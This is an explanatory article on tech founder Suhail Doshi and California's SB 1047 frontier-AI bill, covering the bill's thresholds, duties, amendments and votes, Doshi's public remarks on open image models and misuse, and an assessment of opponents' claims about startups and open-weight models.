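# Suhail Doshi and the opposition to California's SB 1047

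## Who Suhail Doshi is and what SB 1047 proposed

Suhail Doshi is a software entrepreneur who co-founded the analytics company Mixpanel and later founded Playground AI, which makes image-generation tools. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the opposition spoke for startups and open-source developers, Doshi's field, but the public arguments against the bill came from other people and aren't evidence of his own views on AI law.

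### Doshi's career

Doshi and Tim Trefren, both students at Arizona State University, founded Mixpanel in 2009, according to Contrary Research. Its software records what people do inside a website or app, such as clicks and form submissions. *Data Analytics for the Mobile Web* (Levine, 2012), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that Mixpanel was recording 4 billion actions a month.

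Doshi's next company, Mighty, built a fast web browser. Product Hunt, a site that showcases new software, reported that the browser promised users more than 50 open tabs without a slowdown. Doshi stopped working on it in November 2022, after three and a half years. In a Twitter thread, Doshi (2022) explained that his team could make browsing perhaps twice as fast, but not five or ten times, and would now build creative tools with AI. Playground AI appeared by the end of that year and later released an image model of its own, Playground v2. In December 2025, Playground (2025) announced that a new team had been running it since an acquisition late that year.

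### Which developers the bill covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists him as author. An earlier version, amended on 16 April, lists Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. *Bill Texts*, on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, lists four sponsors, all Democrats.

Nearly everything in the bill depended on the definition of a covered model. A model was covered only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices at the start of training. The developer estimated this cost itself, and the estimate only had to be reasonable.

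The bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, are equivalent when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper, the dollar threshold would determine who was covered. At half that price, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could reset the compute threshold by regulation, but not the $100 million minimum, which was adjusted only for inflation. The agency therefore could not extend the bill to a company that spent, say, $20 million on training.

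The bill also covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A startup that built a product on somebody else's model, or fine-tuned one for a few hundred thousand dollars, had no developer duties.

The original developer had some responsibility for what others did with its model. The bill defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies altered in ways other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. A fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a model fine-tuned for less money, as is usual, was neither a covered model nor a derivative. It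 is hard to believe that the drafters meant this. The wording may not have mattered much, because the original developer had to test for the risks of "post-training modifications" anyway, and the bill defined that phrase to include fine-tuning of any size.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models open source, though the term is a little loose. The bill had no separate category for them and applied the same thresholds whether a company published its weights or kept them on its own servers.

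### What counted as a critical harm

The duties were all aimed at preventing what the bill called critical harm, and the threshold was high. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The last category, other grave harms to public safety of "comparable severity", was vaguer and would have been open to legal dispute.

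In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs to which the covered model did not materially contribute. Ordinary misuse of an image generator, such as faking a photograph of a politician, fell far short of these harms.

### What a developer had to do

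Before training began, the bill required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the safeguards, the tests for critical-harm risk and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The company had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety or trade secrets or to comply with confidentiality law. The Attorney General could request the unredacted version.

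The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model, modified or not, that the developer controlled. The final text therefore did not require developers of open-weight models to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which developers cannot do.

Under the bill, a developer had to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm before releasing it or using it for much beyond testing. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. These requirements were not limited to copies under the developer's control, so a company that published its weights had to consider in advance what other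 people might do with them.

Reasonable care is a familiar standard from negligence law, but nobody had applied it to AI models on this scale. The bill listed factors for courts to consider: the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a developer could follow its own protocol fully and still lose in court.

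From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the report, again with limited redactions. Each developer would also have had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Safety incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

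The bill's whistleblower protections applied more broadly than its other provisions. The bill barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could report such a risk even if the model was below the bill's thresholds and the company had broken no law. The protections also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers.

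Cloud companies had fewer duties. The operator of a large computing cluster had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. A cluster counted as large if its theoretical capacity reached 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

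### Who could enforce it

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could bring a civil action. It gave members of the public no right to sue, although an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction.

The largest fines would have been capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a late report alone would not have triggered them. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction, damages and legal costs. Developers could not have used their terms of service to shift liability to customers.

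The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry. The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations but would have had no power to issue fines. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to be built if the legislature funded it.

### How the text changed between February and August

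People argued about SB 1047 for seven months, but the bill changed during that time, so they were often arguing about different versions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for its hearing on 2 April, summarised a bill with duties for developers and for providers of computing power, a state body to oversee them, and a public cloud cluster. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the official summaries of later versions, which kept this outline but changed much of the detail.

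The spring versions of the bill required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for later modifications by other people. The bill called this a "positive safety determination" until 16 April, when the name changed to "limited duty exemption". A developer who could not make the determination had to build in a shutdown capability before training. It also had to certify its compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division could charge fees. The shutdown and certification duties applied to developers of "nonderivative" covered models, so the scheme largely excluded derivative models.

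The bill's 5 June amendments relaxed the test by requiring developers to "provide reasonable assurance" that a hazardous capability was absent, which is easier than ruling out the possibility. They also extended incident reporting to derivative versions in the developer's own custody, control or possession.

The amendments of 20 June removed the exemption and required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol and have a shutdown capability. They replaced the old test with a ban on releasing a covered model *or a derivative* if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm. They also created the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the division. Amendments on 3 July added annual audits, starting in 2028.

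Amendments on 19 August removed the perjury provision, the Frontier Model Division and the division's fees. They replaced the sworn certificate with a statement of compliance to the Attorney General, who also took over the incident reports. The release ban had covered a risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, but now covered only a risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one. The amendments also moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026, a change that did not favour developers. The last amendments, on 22 August, made only slight changes to the summary.

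The summaries describe a covered model only "as defined", so they don't show when the dollar thresholds were added. The bill sent to the governor included both the $100 million threshold and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

Critics who said in April that executives would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, to a new agency that could charge them fees, were describing the bill correctly. The same complaint was out of date in September because those provisions were no longer in the bill.

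### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the vote as 32 to 1. The bill was still in its spring version, which included the exemption and the perjury clause.

Published counts of the Assembly vote on 28 August differ. The official record, the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes. Seventy-seven members answered the roll call that morning, so at least 13 of them did not vote on the bill.

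The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Senate votes against the bill had risen from one in May to nine, although the bill had become milder in most respects. It reached Newsom on 9 September.

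## What Doshi has said about open models, misuse and AI law

Suhail Doshi is not known to have commented publicly on SB 1047, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulatory capture (when firms shape the rules that govern them to keep out competitors), or AI law in the years since. He posts often on X, so he may have commented there in a post that is now hard to find. Most of what is known about his views on AI comes from long interviews about his products, and the two most useful took place before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047.

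Doshi is a startup founder who released an open-weight model, and many people like him opposed the bill, but that isn't enough to infer his other views. Someone can favour open release without doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe, and can oppose a particular law without holding either view. The comments published with *Open Letter*, a September 2024 petition asking Newsom for a veto, show that opponents had different, sometimes nearly opposite, reasons. Rohan Tandon of the company Panther Labs dismissed AI as "overblown marketing", while Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, thought the bill would kill the open development that AI safety research needs.

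There is good evidence that Doshi favoured open release, at least for his own image model in 2023, but none that he doubted catastrophic risk or opposed the bill.

### The quarrel over AI art

Doshi got into a public fight over AI art in 2022. Around October, he posted images he had made with a generator and wrote that he believed AI art is art. In *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi*, an early 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled that a week of abuse followed on Twitter and Reddit, including death threats.

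Doshi said he felt defensive at first, then started talking to some of the people who were angry with him. He came away thinking that most of them felt threatened because they loved making art, sometimes barely earned money from it, and now saw software that seemed to make it obsolete. He said programmers tend to miss this because they like automation. He suggested to one critic that artists could use the new tools in their existing work, since their drawing skills would still give them an advantage. He accepted that this was no comfort to someone who simply loves drawing with a pencil, but he didn't think software would replace that soon. He compared it to concerts, which people still go to even though the sound is better on Spotify.

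Doshi makes music himself, and his optimism drew on its history. Cheap drum machines let people build songs from samples, and hip hop grew out of them. Later, music software produced sounds that no instrument could make, and bands still kept playing. He may well be right about music, but that doesn't settle who loses income in the meantime, and it is irrelevant to whether a very capable model could help somebody build a weapon.

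Some of the anger was about imitation, because users often typed the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, into their prompts to get pictures in his style. Doshi expected the habit to die out as the tools improved. In December 2023 he said that users typed artists' names because they "don't know how else to get an image that looks interesting". He proposed a better product rather than a rule, for instance one that could pick up a style from five or six reference images.

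### Why Playground gave away its model

Playground started partly because of another company's open release. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, gave Doshi a preview of the image model Stable Diffusion a week or two before publishing its weights in 2022. Doshi told The Cognitive Revolution that the preview helped convince him that image generation needed proper controls and not just a text box. Playground later used Stable Diffusion models.

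In December 2023 Playground released Playground v2, which it had trained from scratch, with weights that anyone could download and use commercially. Two days later, in another podcast interview, Latent Space's *The AI-First Graphics Editor*, Doshi said he had trained the model because he thought image generation was getting too little investment. He thought the technology was impressive but had little practical use, like language models at the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system. These reasons do not explain why he released the weights.

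The first reason he gave for the release was to return a favour. The people who built things with Stable Diffusion had "given us so much", he said, and he hoped this was what the Homebrew Computer Club, a hobbyist group of the 1970s, had felt like when personal computers first appeared. He marvelled that someone would have sample code two days after an academic paper came out, and that within days there would be a trained model and nine competing products. He also thought open image models had stalled. The last milestone he could name was Stable Diffusion XL, from July of that year.

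He also wanted to help university researchers. Companies usually publish only the finished version of a model, but Playground also published two earlier versions, trained at resolutions of 256 and 512 pixels. Doshi said that academics could often use just one A100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or eight at best. He hoped that starting from a partly trained model would let them do research they otherwise couldn't.

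The model's design served the same purpose. Playground kept the architecture exactly the same as Stable Diffusion XL's because people had already written tools for that architecture. One was ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user guide a picture's composition, for example with a pose or an outline. Users could retrain ControlNet for Playground v2 with hardly any new code. Doshi said he didn't want to fragment the community with different architectures.

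This was also good business, and Doshi was open about how Playground would benefit. The company planned to watch how people used the model, find out what annoyed them, such as misshapen eyes, and fix it in the next version.

Doshi's reasons for making Playground v2 open were about giving people something to build on. He did not make the political arguments for openness that others were making at the time. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* said that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and warned that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. The supporters whom Meta (2023) listed in a statement on its open Llama models said that open innovation brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust". Doshi's reasons would make sense even to someone who wanted strict laws for much more dangerous models.

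It is also unclear how far Doshi's commitment to openness went. He said Playground would "certainly" train a better model than v2, which it had just given away, but he didn't promise to release that one too. In Playground's own test, people preferred v2 to Stable Diffusion XL about 70 percent of the time, but Doshi readily admitted that Midjourney, a competitor that keeps its weights private, was better than either. He did not say whether he would have released a model that led the field.

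That question may have come up the following spring. The podcast The Gradient released an episode with Doshi on 16 May 2024, five days before the Senate first passed SB 1047. Judging by its title, one chapter is about when to stop open-sourcing, but the title doesn't show what Doshi said.

### What worried him about image models

Two days after giving away a model, Doshi was worried about misuse. Swyx, one of the Latent Space hosts, offered him a few subjects to comment on, including sexual images and copyrighted material. Doshi passed over copyright and went straight to safety, which he called "really important". He thought fake images, audio and video would be among the biggest risks of the coming US election year. He imagined a relative who had watched a video of President Biden and couldn't believe what Biden had said. He thought it would be very hard to explain the truth to that person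 when many people had still never heard of ChatGPT. He expected this to be a problem in 2024 and 2025.

Swyx then raised the argument that models trained on sexual images get better at drawing bodies. Doshi said that Playground removed such images from its training data so that its safety filters had less to catch. He didn't think training on nudity was wrong in itself, because a model can legitimately learn human anatomy. He was more concerned with "how you go and use it". He was alarmed by the idea of a model that could generate nudes and also keep a person's face the same from one picture to the next. He was evidently thinking of fake sexual images of real people, though he didn't say so. He declined to describe the "very, very unsavory, terrible things" that he and his colleagues saw on the site every day.

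About twenty minutes earlier, Swyx had asked what research he hoped the open weights would lead to. Doshi first named character consistency, which means keeping a face the same across images. So he was inviting outsiders to develop one half of the combination he feared. He didn't mention this, and the hosts didn't ask him about it.

Playground could block requests on its own website, but not requests to a copy of the model running on someone else's computer. This is a basic difficulty with releasing weights, for image models as much as for larger systems. Of the precautions Doshi described, only filtering the training data would have affected a downloaded copy. Even that was weak protection, since anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model on the missing images.

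He also found it hard to say where the limits should be on Playground's own site. Museums display many nudes, and people disagree about what is tasteful. Classrooms of children used the product, and a child could scroll past something unsuitable even without nudity. The company had recently done what he called "a big sprint on safety", but he did not claim that this had settled the matter.

None of this shows what Doshi thought of SB 1047. The bill did not cover harms like these, so someone with his worries could have thought it irrelevant. His remark about use resembles an argument that opponents made in 2024. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wrote "Regulate use cases" in his comment on *Open Letter*. But Doshi was talking about which pictures to put in a training set, not what the law should cover.

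The same caution applies to Doshi's account of daily abuse on his site. He was describing the work of moderating a website, before the bill existed. His account would fit well with the complaint in R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that the bill would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

### Catastrophic risk and the executive order

Doshi's comments on more advanced AI were about how to build it. In the Latent Space interview, the hosts asked which unsolved question in AI he would work on if he weren't running Playground. He questioned the common assumption that combining text, images and audio would eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. He suspected there were many more kinds of data to learn from, and wondered about a model that could represent the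 physics of the whole Earth.

This suggests that AGI may need more ingredients than people assume, but it doesn't show that Doshi is sceptical about AI risk. Someone can believe that a technology will take longer to build and still think it will be dangerous, and Doshi didn't discuss the danger.

Nobody in the interview brought up AI law, although Biden had signed an executive order only weeks before that would make some AI companies report to the government. Other founders had already reacted to the order. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", the Press Herald reported. One such post from Doshi would be better evidence of his position than his remarks about image models.

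### Which letters he signed

Doshi did not sign *Open Letter*, one of the petitions that circulated in 2023 and 2024. It had 228 signatures by mid-September 2024, and none of the signatories listed Playground as their employer. Seven people from Black Forest Labs, another maker of image models, did sign. They included its chief executive, Robin Rombach, who had trained Stable Diffusion and had talked to Doshi's team about the design of such models. Anyone could sign through a web form, but most of California's founders didn't, and the absence of Doshi's signature doesn't show that he supported the bill.

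He is also not among the supporters listed in Meta's 2023 statement, but that matters less because the statement endorsed open models without taking a position on any particular law.

The evidence on whether Doshi signed other letters is incomplete. Mozilla displays only the first 82 of its letter's 1,821 signatories, and he isn't among them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of concern about the executive order. The Press Herald named Lütke, Amjad Masad of Replit and Arthur Mensch of Mistral among the signatories, but it didn't list them all, so Doshi could have signed too. It is also unknown whether he was one of the individuals who joined the R Street letter.

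If Doshi signed anything against SB 1047, it was most likely a letter that the startup investor Y Combinator sent to two Assembly committee chairs in June 2024. He had gone through Y Combinator's programme with both Mixpanel and Mighty and was now running an AI startup, so he was the sort of founder it was looking for. More than 140 founders signed, and Y Combinator's head of public policy said the letter came together in less than 48 hours. Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported these details in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* but didn't list the names.

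Even if confirmed, Doshi's signature would show only what he thought of the bill in June. The founders objected to a version that still had the perjury clause. They also feared its shutdown requirement could become a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The final text had no perjury clause and only a limited shutdown duty, so a founder who signed in June might have objected much less by the time the bill reached Newsom.

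## Would the bill have burdened startups and open-source developers?

Opponents of SB 1047 made two arguments about small companies, often together. They said that startups would have to comply with the bill, and that large developers would stop publishing model weights for fear of lawsuits, so startups would lose the free models they build on. The first argument was weak when applied to the version of the bill that reached Newsom. The second was stronger, but it depended on a prediction about how a handful of large companies would act.

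### The claim that startups would have to comply

Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, made this case most fully. One of its partners, Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, set it out on 19 June. The firm's chief legal officer then put it in a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024). Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some startups already spend over $100 million training a model, and many more soon will.
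2. A startup that modifies somebody else's covered model also falls under the bill.
3. The duties are expensive, and they weigh most on companies without in-house lawyers.
4. So the bill would handicap startups and help their largest competitors.

On the first premise, a16z wrote that even early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. Its evidence was that several companies it had funded had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model. Wiener had already said in a public letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. If that was right, no startup had a covered model on the market, whatever it had spent.

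The forecast was more plausible than the claim about the present, but a16z argued for it badly. The firm counted at least three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for *fine-tuning* a covered model, not for training a new one. Nor did any of the three models come from a struggling startup. They were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4.

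Both Midha and a16z argued from the falling price of computing. a16z cited the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would cover a modern smartphone. This is a good objection to a limit based on operations alone. But the bill already had a $100 million minimum when Midha spoke, since he discussed it, and cheaper computing makes that minimum harder to reach. Midha also said that the threshold would cover many more developers as better algorithms let smaller models match the largest ones of 2024. But a model that needs fewer operations is less likely to cross the threshold, which ought to worry people who wanted a strict bill.

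In its second premise, a16z confused the definition of a derivative with that of a developer. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a derivative had no general threshold. Under the final text, though, making a derivative did not make someone a developer with duties. The firm's objection about the cost of fine-tuning was stronger. The clause it quoted on 2 August had a compute threshold but no dollar minimum, so the $10 million minimum was evidently added in the amendments later that month.

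Midha also asked whether training costs included salaries, data, human feedback, earlier training runs and the cost of a base model. The final text settled most of this by counting only the cost of computing power and treating fine-tuning separately. It did not make clear whether earlier runs counted, so a company that spent $50 million on failed attempts and $60 million on the successful run would have needed legal advice on whether its model passed the bill's $100 million threshold.

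### Playground as a worked example

Playground is a useful test case because it is the kind of company the opponents described, a venture-backed startup that trained its own models and gave some of them away. It announced that it had raised $40.8 million.

If the company had spent every dollar on computing for a single model, with nothing left for salaries or for serving its users, it would have reached about 41 percent of the bill's $100 million threshold. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which the bill's two thresholds coincide, it could have bought 4.1 × 10^25 operations, also 41 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

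The bill's thresholds were based on cloud prices, so a company with cheaper computing could cross one on a smaller budget. Doshi told Latent Space that Playground ran its own infrastructure to keep costs down. Even so, to cross a threshold, Playground would have had to pay less than 41 cents for each dollar's worth of cloud computing and buy nothing else.

The two technical papers on Playground's models, both of which list Doshi as a co-author, give no training cost or total compute. *Playground v3* (Liu, Akhgari and colleagues, 2024) does give the model's size, 24 billion parameters, which allows a rough check. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data the model processes. To use 10^26 operations, a model of that size would have to process about 7 × 10^14 pieces. If a full-size image comes to around 4,000 pieces, as in similar models,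 that is about 170 billion images, counting repeats. Playground trained partly on smaller images, which would make the number higher. The company is very unlikely to have processed anywhere near that many.

Playground was closer to the fine-tuning threshold, at least on paper. Playground v3 used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, to interpret users' prompts. Liu and colleagues trained a new image model alongside Llama without changing Llama's weights, so they did not fine-tune it. Llama 3 8B was also not a covered model. If it had been, the combined system might have counted as a derivative, because the definition included copies combined with other software, but Playground still would not have been its developer.

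The bill would have applied to a company like Playground only if it raised about two and a half times as much money and spent all of it on one training run, or if somebody released a covered model and Playground fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations. At the same price as before, that fine-tuning would have cost $30 million, almost three quarters of everything the company had raised. If computing became three times cheaper, it would cost about $10 million, or a quarter of the total raised. Fine-tuning is the more plausible route, though a startup would need an unusual reason to do it on that scale.

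Growth in training spending could change the answer. a16z cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If the price of a computing operation halved every two years, spending would grow about 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, a startup whose largest training run cost $10 million in 2024 would spend $29 million a year later and $84 million the year after, and would pass $100 million early in the third year. It would also have to raise hundreds of millions of dollars to keep up. The third premise would then be much weaker, because a hypothetical compliance cost of $1 million would be 1 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered.

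A company training a very large image generator would have had one fair complaint, that the bill covered models based on their scale and cost, with no exception for those that could do little harm. The company would have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit, though it is hard to see how the model's pictures could cause mass casualties.

### The claim that open weights would disappear

Engine, a non-profit that lobbies for startups, made the indirect argument in a letter to Wiener on 6 August, Engine (2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made it more bluntly the next day, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. The steps are these:

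1. Startups build on open-weight models because this spares them the most expensive part of the work.
2. The bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misuses its model.
3. The developer cannot control copies that other people have downloaded.
4. Cautious developers will therefore stop releasing weights, and startups will have less to build on.

Playground's history supports the first step. In *Playground v2.5*, Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024) said they were releasing that model's weights partly because they had gained so much from the open-source community. The community had benefited in return, as people had downloaded Playground v2 more than 135,000 times in a single month. But the bill would not have covered the weights that Playground depended on, those of Stable Diffusion XL and Llama 3 8B.

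The bill threatened future flagship models. If Llama 3.1 405B took a little over 3 × 10^25 operations, one more year of 4.1-fold growth would put its successor past 10^26. Meta could have kept that successor private and continued to publish the smaller models that most startups can afford to run. That would still have been a loss, but a smaller one than Lofgren described.

Finally, she predicted that developers would stop releasing open models, which she called "the natural response." a16z had some evidence for this, since Meta had recently said it would not release a new version of Llama in the European Union because of the rules there. So a large developer will keep an open model out of a place whose laws it dislikes. But to avoid California, Meta would have to give up business in its home state or publish nothing at all, and either would hurt the company far more than skipping Europe did.

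### When a stranger misuses a released model

In a hypothetical hard case, a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, and uses the modified model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage.

The stranger has committed serious crimes under existing law. But $50,000 is far below the fine-tuning threshold, so the stranger is not a developer and has no duties under the bill.

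To hold the original company liable, California's Attorney General would have had to show that the attack met the bill's definition of a critical harm and that the company had broken one of its duties. A cyberattack could meet that definition only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. The duty at issue would most likely have been the duty to take reasonable care, and the case would probably have depended on the company's testing. The bill required each safety protocol to describe in detail how the tests dealt with later modifications. A company would have had a good defence if it had tried hard to strip the safeguards itself and found little danger, but would have struggled to defend itself if it had tested only the finished model with its safeguards intact.

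The company's lawyers might also have argued that no covered model had caused the harm, because the definition of a derivative left out cheaply fine-tuned copies. The Attorney General would presumably have answered that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

Midha said the bill made developers responsible for "any misuse", like a carmaker who must pay for every crash in a modified car. That was wrong, at least about the final text, because a developer who took reasonable care would not have been liable. A narrower version of Lofgren's worry was valid, since a careless developer could have been liable for what a stranger did, and the sums might have been large. The fine for a first violation would have been at most $15 million in this example, but the Attorney General could also have sought monetary and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. If the loss were $600 million,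 a company's lawyers would worry much more about the damages than about the fine.

Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the developer's size, and that the bill added only suits by the Attorney General. a16z answered that software contracts usually prevent negligence claims over purely economic losses. That is a reasonable answer about a customer whose software fails, but it does not help much here, because most victims of the attack would never have signed a contract with the developer. Still, courts had little experience with suits against a model's maker over a criminal's use of it, and the bill would have removed any doubt that the maker had a duty.

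Wiener also overstated his case. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed the developer's failure. But even the milder final text allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

The shutdown duty did not extend to copies held by other people. In July Wiener said he had always meant it to cover only models within the developer's control, and that a recent amendment made this "crystal clear". a16z disagreed, pointing out that the definition limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control but put no such limit on covered models themselves. The firm seems to have been right about the wording, because the final text applies the limit to both.

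The bill still contained some duties that suited open-weight models poorly. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could trace the actions of a derivative model to that derivative, which is hard when anyone can alter the original in private. They would also have had to submit compliance statements every year for as long as the model remained in public use. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but people can keep using downloaded copies indefinitely, so a developer of open weights might have had to keep filing long after it lost interest in the model.

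The bill also set the same rules for open and closed models, but those rules could have restricted open models more. Users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights much more easily than from a model on a company's servers, so under the ban on risky releases the same model might have been legal to offer as an online service but illegal to publish. The bill was not the ban on open-source AI that some opponents described, but it could have stopped the open release of the most dangerous models. Whether that restriction is a fault depends on whether such models are coming. Midha thought the fears were "largely science fiction". Wiener's reply to Lofgren on 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), cited security experts who thought AI was close to being able to help build biological weapons.

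### Prison and leaving California

Wiener's angry July letter came a week after a16z published its own open letter, Fortune (2024) reported. He objected most strongly to a line in Y Combinator's letter warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", which he called a scare tactic. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, he wrote, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not be a crime.

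In its August letter, a16z mostly accepted the legal point, though it preferred the word "willfulness" to Wiener's "intentional". It objected that the certificates would require executives to swear to the size of possible harms and the chance that the safeguards would fail, which are matters of judgement. The firm expected lawyers to tell their clients to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates useless. This was a much better objection than the one about jail, and the legislature addressed it later that month by removing the perjury clause.

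Y Combinator had argued that developers would leave California because companies based elsewhere would escape the bill. Wiener answered that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. a16z replied, correctly, that the bill contained no such wording, and the final definition of a developer does not mention California either. Wiener was relying on how courts usually apply state laws. A court could fairly easily have applied the ban on risky releases to a Texas company selling in California, but the duties that applied before training would have been harder to enforce against it.

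a16z also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states. Lawyers often make arguments that do not fit together, and they are entitled to. As predictions, however, these two conflict: a law that follows a company to Texas gives it little reason to move there.

Neither side had good evidence about whether the bill would make companies leave California. a16z noted that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, but these things happened before the bill existed and for many reasons. Wiener pointed out that people had also predicted an exodus over the privacy law, and that the industry had stayed. His comparison is more relevant, but a privacy law is not much like a rule that can stop a product's release.

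### Vague standards and nervous investors

The August amendments only partly addressed the bill's vagueness. a16z had complained that developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, which the bill defined only as something short of certainty. The final text required reasonable care instead, but it still lacked the agreed tests that a16z said a developer or auditor would need to determine whether a model was safe enough. Developers had to consider industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose most relevant document was still a draft. Wiener told Lofgren that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act. He had a point, but a company training a model in 2025 would still have had to guess how much care was enough.

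The final text did more to address other complaints. Engine had objected that certifying a model's safety before training it would be "guesswork at best". The final text required developers to assess the model before release, though they still had to write their testing plan before training. a16z had feared that competitors could get confidential safety reports through public records requests, and the final text exempted protocols and audit reports from those requests.

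The amendments did not satisfy investors or some members of Congress. On 19 August, a group of House members acknowledged the changes but said that substantial problems remained, in a letter also published by the House Science Committee Democrats. They defended openness as a way for small firms to reach the market. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors, had opposed the bill on 6 August in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, NVCA (2024). It still opposed the bill after the amendments, and on 12 September it asked Newsom for a veto in a second letter, NVCA (2024).

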